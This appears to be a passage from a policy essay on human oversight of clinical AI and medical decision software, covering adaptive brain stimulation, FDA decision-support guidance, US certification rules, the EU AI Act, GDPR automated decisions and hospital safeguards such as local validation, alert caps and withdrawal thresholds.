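Electrical signals from the heart, or disturbances caused by movement, can also look like beta activity and make the device raise or lower the current inappropriately. Beta activity is a poor guide to tremor, and some patients have too little of it to use. Medication can change beta activity over time, so clinicians need to review the thresholds periodically.

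Clinicians therefore limit what the device can do. They choose the brain signal and the thresholds, and set the lowest and highest current it may use. The software also smooths the signal and can wait between adjustments, but Koeglsperger and colleagues consider these built-in protections too basic to handle disturbances from movement well. The current limits still help, because a clinician can test both extremes in the clinic. If the patient tolerates both, a wrong adjustment at home is less likely to cause serious harm, although hours at the wrong strength could still leave her stiff or unsteady.

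The clinician can use this kind of control without trusting an opaque model, because current devices follow thresholds that she can read and change, even if nobody fully understands how beta activity produces symptoms. This control is also much easier to reverse than surgery, since she can reduce the current or return to constant stimulation. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that AI is not ready for independent decisions in neurosurgery should not rule out every device that acts on its own, because here the clinician has delegated a narrow choice and can take it back.

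At the next visit, the clinician can examine recordings of the brain signal and recognise many of the disturbances that misled the device. She also needs to know how the patient felt at the time, which a diary or a movement sensor can show, to tell whether an adjustment helped. The patient's preference may not match these records. In ADAPT-PD, about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours with it. They may have valued steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at particular times of day, or they may have expected the new treatment to be better. The clinician should ask why, but the patient should choose if the treatment is safe and she understands that she is giving up some good hours.

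## What law and hospitals require as safeguards

A clinician can test a brain stimulator's highest and lowest currents before the patient goes home. Few other systems have such a simple safeguard, so lawmakers mostly rely on a person to review the software's recommendations. In the United States, the main legal question is whether the company has made that review possible. European law also places duties on the hospital.

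### The American test of independent review

In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without the FDA's clearance or approval. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It is not binding, but it shows how the agency reads the statute. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four conditions:

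1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports the decision of a health professional, not a patient, and does not direct that decision.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and not to rely mainly on them.

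The condition about images and signals already gives the FDA authority over much of the software used in neurosurgery. A program that analyzes brain scans is a device no matter how clearly it presents the reasons for its output. Sturgeon, which analyzes data from a DNA sequencer, would presumably be a device too if a company sold it in the United States. The independent-review condition matters most for software that uses the written record, such as a program that calculates a risk score or suggests a diagnosis.

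FDA holds that software for a critical, urgent decision cannot meet the condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendations, because they are unlikely to have time. Software that gives a single recommendation would normally count as a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

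| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |
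| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |

In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, officials say that software counts as a device if it detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's information and raises an alarm. Epic's sepsis model appears to fit that description, as does a program that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. But the officials add that some software that warns of harm within 24 hours might not count as a device, so a company whose software predicts deterioration over the next day cannot be sure which rules apply.

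Treating software for urgent decisions as a medical device makes sense because regulators can examine it before it reaches the ward, when there is time. However, this review does not give the nurse who receives an alert any more time to assess it.

The FDA is much more lenient about complexity. It recommends that the company describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies, "regardless of the complexity of the software". The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data. Officials said at the briefing that even a language model may pass if it lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

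With an opaque model, the only basis a doctor can review is evidence that the system is usually right, and she cannot tell from that evidence whether a particular output is wrong. FDA also notes that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching test results to the criteria in a guideline. Unlike a neural network, a rule-based reminder can show this.

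Companies do not routinely have to show that clinicians catch errors either. According to the guidance, developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but FDA has no specific recommendations about what evidence would be enough. In most of the experiments, explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice, so the obvious test would be to give clinicians some outputs known to be wrong and count how many they reject. Without such a test, a product can pass based on its label and its maker's stated intentions.

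The test also applies to one product at a time. The FDA recommends that companies avoid information overload by showing the most important information first. But if a doctor gets 60 recommendations in a shift from six products and needs two minutes to review the basis of each, the reviews will take her two hours, even if every product passes. The products' legal status doesn't depend on how much time the hospital gives her for this.

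The FDA lists patient reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can fall outside the definition of a medical device. A doctor cannot find an omission by reading the summary alone, so a hospital should not assume that a summary tool is low-risk just because the FDA does not regulate it.

### What companies must disclose in the United States

For a short time, a separate rule from ONC, the office that certifies health record software, required certified developers to give hospitals a "model card" for any predictive tool they supplied with that software. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by the health technology association HIMSS, the card had to cover the tool's intended uses, unsuitable uses, and training and test data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply.

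Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all of these disclosure duties, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. It also ends annual review requirements for AI tools, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

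ONC wants to free developers from paperwork so that they can spend more on new products. The government estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion. ONC also reasons that well-established functions will stay on the market even if they are no longer required. That is plausible for family history records, but model cards have been compulsory for less than two years. A company with a poor product has little reason to keep publishing its model card.

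The American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision support rules as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other commenters warned that the proposal would shift work to hospitals, which would have to verify products themselves and negotiate for information they used to receive automatically.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers that they may still have duties under customer contracts, discrimination law and, for some products, FDA rules. A hospital can therefore use its contract to require the old model card, notice of every update and the right to test the system before paying for it. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

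### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the companies that provide high-risk systems and on the organisations that use them ("deployers"). *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI in medical devices and diagnostic tools generally counts as high-risk. Three of the Act's articles directly affect whether anyone can check an output.

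Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the risks demand, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it has worked and identify risks. The article does not require a log as detailed as Decision2Care's, which would let a reviewer repeat each step of a recommendation.

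Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A family may need longer to find out what happened and complain, so a hospital should not treat six months as enough.

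Much of this matches the conditions for effective oversight. Time is not on the list, but a hospital that gives an overseer only ten seconds for each output could hardly claim to support them.

Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet. As Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes affect both developers and users. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk:

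| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Medical devices therefore have until August 2028, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* states. Annex III mostly covers other fields, such as recruitment and credit, but it also includes the triage of emergency patients, so some hospital software may have to comply by the earlier date. Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines.

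The duties could also change before they apply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the final text appeared, predicted that companies would face the AI Act and the existing medical device rules in parallel, because medical devices had not received the exemption that machinery did. But Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High Risk* describes a December 2025 proposal by the European Commission to make the device rules the primary framework. Simpler rules would help developers, since Bignami and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance could cost €29,277 a year for one AI system. Patients would lose protection if simplifying the rules removed the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers.

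### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but such a decision generally can't use health data without suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

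European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, a hospital cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having a doctor click "approve", because the decision is still solely automated.

In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that calculated credit scores was itself making automated decisions if lenders drew strongly on the scores. A surgical risk score that doctors nearly always follow when they refuse patients surgery looks similar, although the court was not considering hospitals and might treat a doctor's judgement differently.

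When an exception for consent allows a decision to be made solely by automated means, the patient can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. This helps a patient whom software has left off a waiting list, because a doctor can add her to it, but it comes too late for a patient who has already lost healthy brain tissue.

### What a hospital can do

These laws leave most of the practical work to the hospital. Agyei proposes responsibilities for every stage of a system's life, from purchase to compensation for patients, and notes that the law does not yet impose all of them. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, recommends validating models and monitoring them after launch. Neither work tests its proposals experimentally. Much of the evidence for the individual steps comes from the history of Epic's sepsis model.

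Strong evidence supports testing a model on local patients. The right cut-off for the sepsis model varied so much between hospitals that a hospital using another's could miss many more patients than it expected. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 patients with sepsis. If 4% of its patients have sepsis, that means about 2,300 records. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 9,200 records. A small hospital could pool records with neighbours that treat similar patients.

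In a silent run, the software produces outputs for current patients for some months, but staff do not see them. Unlike a test on old records, this can reveal that laboratory results reach the model too late to be useful. It also prevents alerts from influencing the diagnoses that researchers later count as correct. Dutta and colleagues showed that a silent run is feasible on a large scale. Staff should analyse the outputs afterwards, because anyone who saw a convincing warning about a current patient would have to act on it.

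A silent run cannot show whether nurses respond to the alerts or whether patients benefit. The hospital could find out by switching the system on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing them with the wards still waiting.

A hospital should limit alerts to the number its staff have time to answer. If the nurses on a ward can spend two hours a shift on sepsis alerts and each alert takes ten minutes, they can answer 12. A cut-off that produces 40 alerts leaves three minutes for each. The hospital can raise the cut-off until it expects about 12 alerts, or pay for more nurses. A higher cut-off will miss more cases, so someone senior should record how many and accept responsibility for the choice. The emergency department that replaced its sepsis alert made such a choice, but its study did not establish the best limit.

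A hospital can check every update by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes before switching. This would take little of the clinicians' time and would show whether the new version misses patients whom the old one caught. The set goes out of date as patients and treatments change, so the hospital also needs to watch current results. The number of alerts per 100 patients is a useful early sign because the hospital can count alerts without waiting for diagnoses. If the number suddenly doubles, something has changed, although the cause could be a flu outbreak rather than the software.

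Hospitals should have independent reviewers check a sample of the system's outputs. Reviewers should not know what the clinician decided, or they may simply agree with her. They also need to look at patients whom the system did not flag. At the Michigan hospital, a random sample of 100 unflagged patients would contain about two missed cases. Reviewers would find more by also examining every unflagged patient who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly. The argument for sampling is mainly statistical, so a hospital would have to measure whether its reviewers find the errors in the sample.

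A hospital should report incidents and record the software version, the output and what the clinician did. It should also record how often staff use the system, because the TruDi reports were hard to interpret without the number of operations. The system's logs should be connected to the hospital's incident procedure, which the West Midlands trust had not done. Reports should include near misses, because if a nurse catches a wrong dose, the same error may still reach another patient.

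**Hospitals should decide in advance when to withdraw a system.** Once staff rely on a system, waiting for more data is easier than withdrawing it, and many organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model long after the Michigan results. A hospital could decide before launch that a named person will switch the system off if sensitivity falls below 50% for two quarters in a row. The right threshold depends on how well staff would do without the system, so the hospital needs to measure that too. Staff also need to practise working without it, or withdrawal may endanger patients. If the software acts without approval, these limits belong in its autonomy safety case.

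The table matches these safeguards to the limits on a clinician's oversight and memory.

| Limit | Legal safeguard | Hospital safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many outputs | FDA advice to avoid information overload | Cap alerts, and sample outputs for review | A higher cut-off misses more cases |
| Too little time | FDA regulates urgent software as a device | Test silently before launch | Nobody can check some outputs in time |
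| Too complex to follow | FDA advice to describe data and validation, and Article 14 of the AI Act | Test on local patients, including unusual groups | The doctor may not know why the system gave an output |
| Changes after launch | Monitoring and suspension under Article 26 | Compare versions, watch results and withdraw at a set limit | A fault in a small group may go unnoticed |
| Too much to remember | Logs under Articles 12 and 26 | Save each output, its inputs and the version, and link logs to incident reports | Logs do not contain the clinician's reasons |

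### Whether a legal duty produces real oversight

A hospital could satisfy a duty of human oversight almost entirely on paper. It could name a doctor as overseer, send her on a course about automation bias and file the certificate. If she then has only seconds to check each output, the duty may have made matters worse, because the hospital can now claim that a person checks every output and can blame her when one is wrong.

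The experiments support part of this objection, because neither AI training nor cognitive forcing reliably kept doctors from following wrong advice. Knowing about automation bias is evidently not enough to prevent it. Bignami and colleagues recommend human review of important clinical decisions as a safeguard against this bias, but they accept that reviewing every output is not always practical or necessary. They propose matching the amount of oversight to the possible harm, which would at least keep reviewers' time for the outputs where it matters most.

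Defenders of the duty can reply that the law can require competence, time and authority, and that inspectors can check for all three. To test competence, a hospital can mix wrong outputs into simulated or past cases and count how many the overseer catches. If she catches 20 of 50, her true rate is probably between 27% and 54%, so she may be missing about half of such errors or more. To check whether she had enough time, an inspector can use the system's logs to see how many outputs she handled and how quickly. To check her authority, an inspector can look at whether her overrides took effect and whether she had to defend them to a manager when agreeing with the system would have needed no defence.

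Some of these measures are easy to misread or manipulate. A screen can be open without anyone reading it, and a low rate of overrides may mean only that the system is accurate. Planted errors are the best test because they measure whether the overseer catches mistakes, which is the overseer's sole job, although staff may learn to recognise the planted ones. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so for now a hospital would have to choose one itself.

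The reply is right that a duty of oversight can be meaningful, but an audit cannot supply information the overseer lacks, such as a fact missing from a summary. If trained people with enough time still miss most of the planted errors, the hospital should stop counting their review as a safeguard. It can give reviewers the missing information, limit the system to decisions that staff can reverse, or not use the system.
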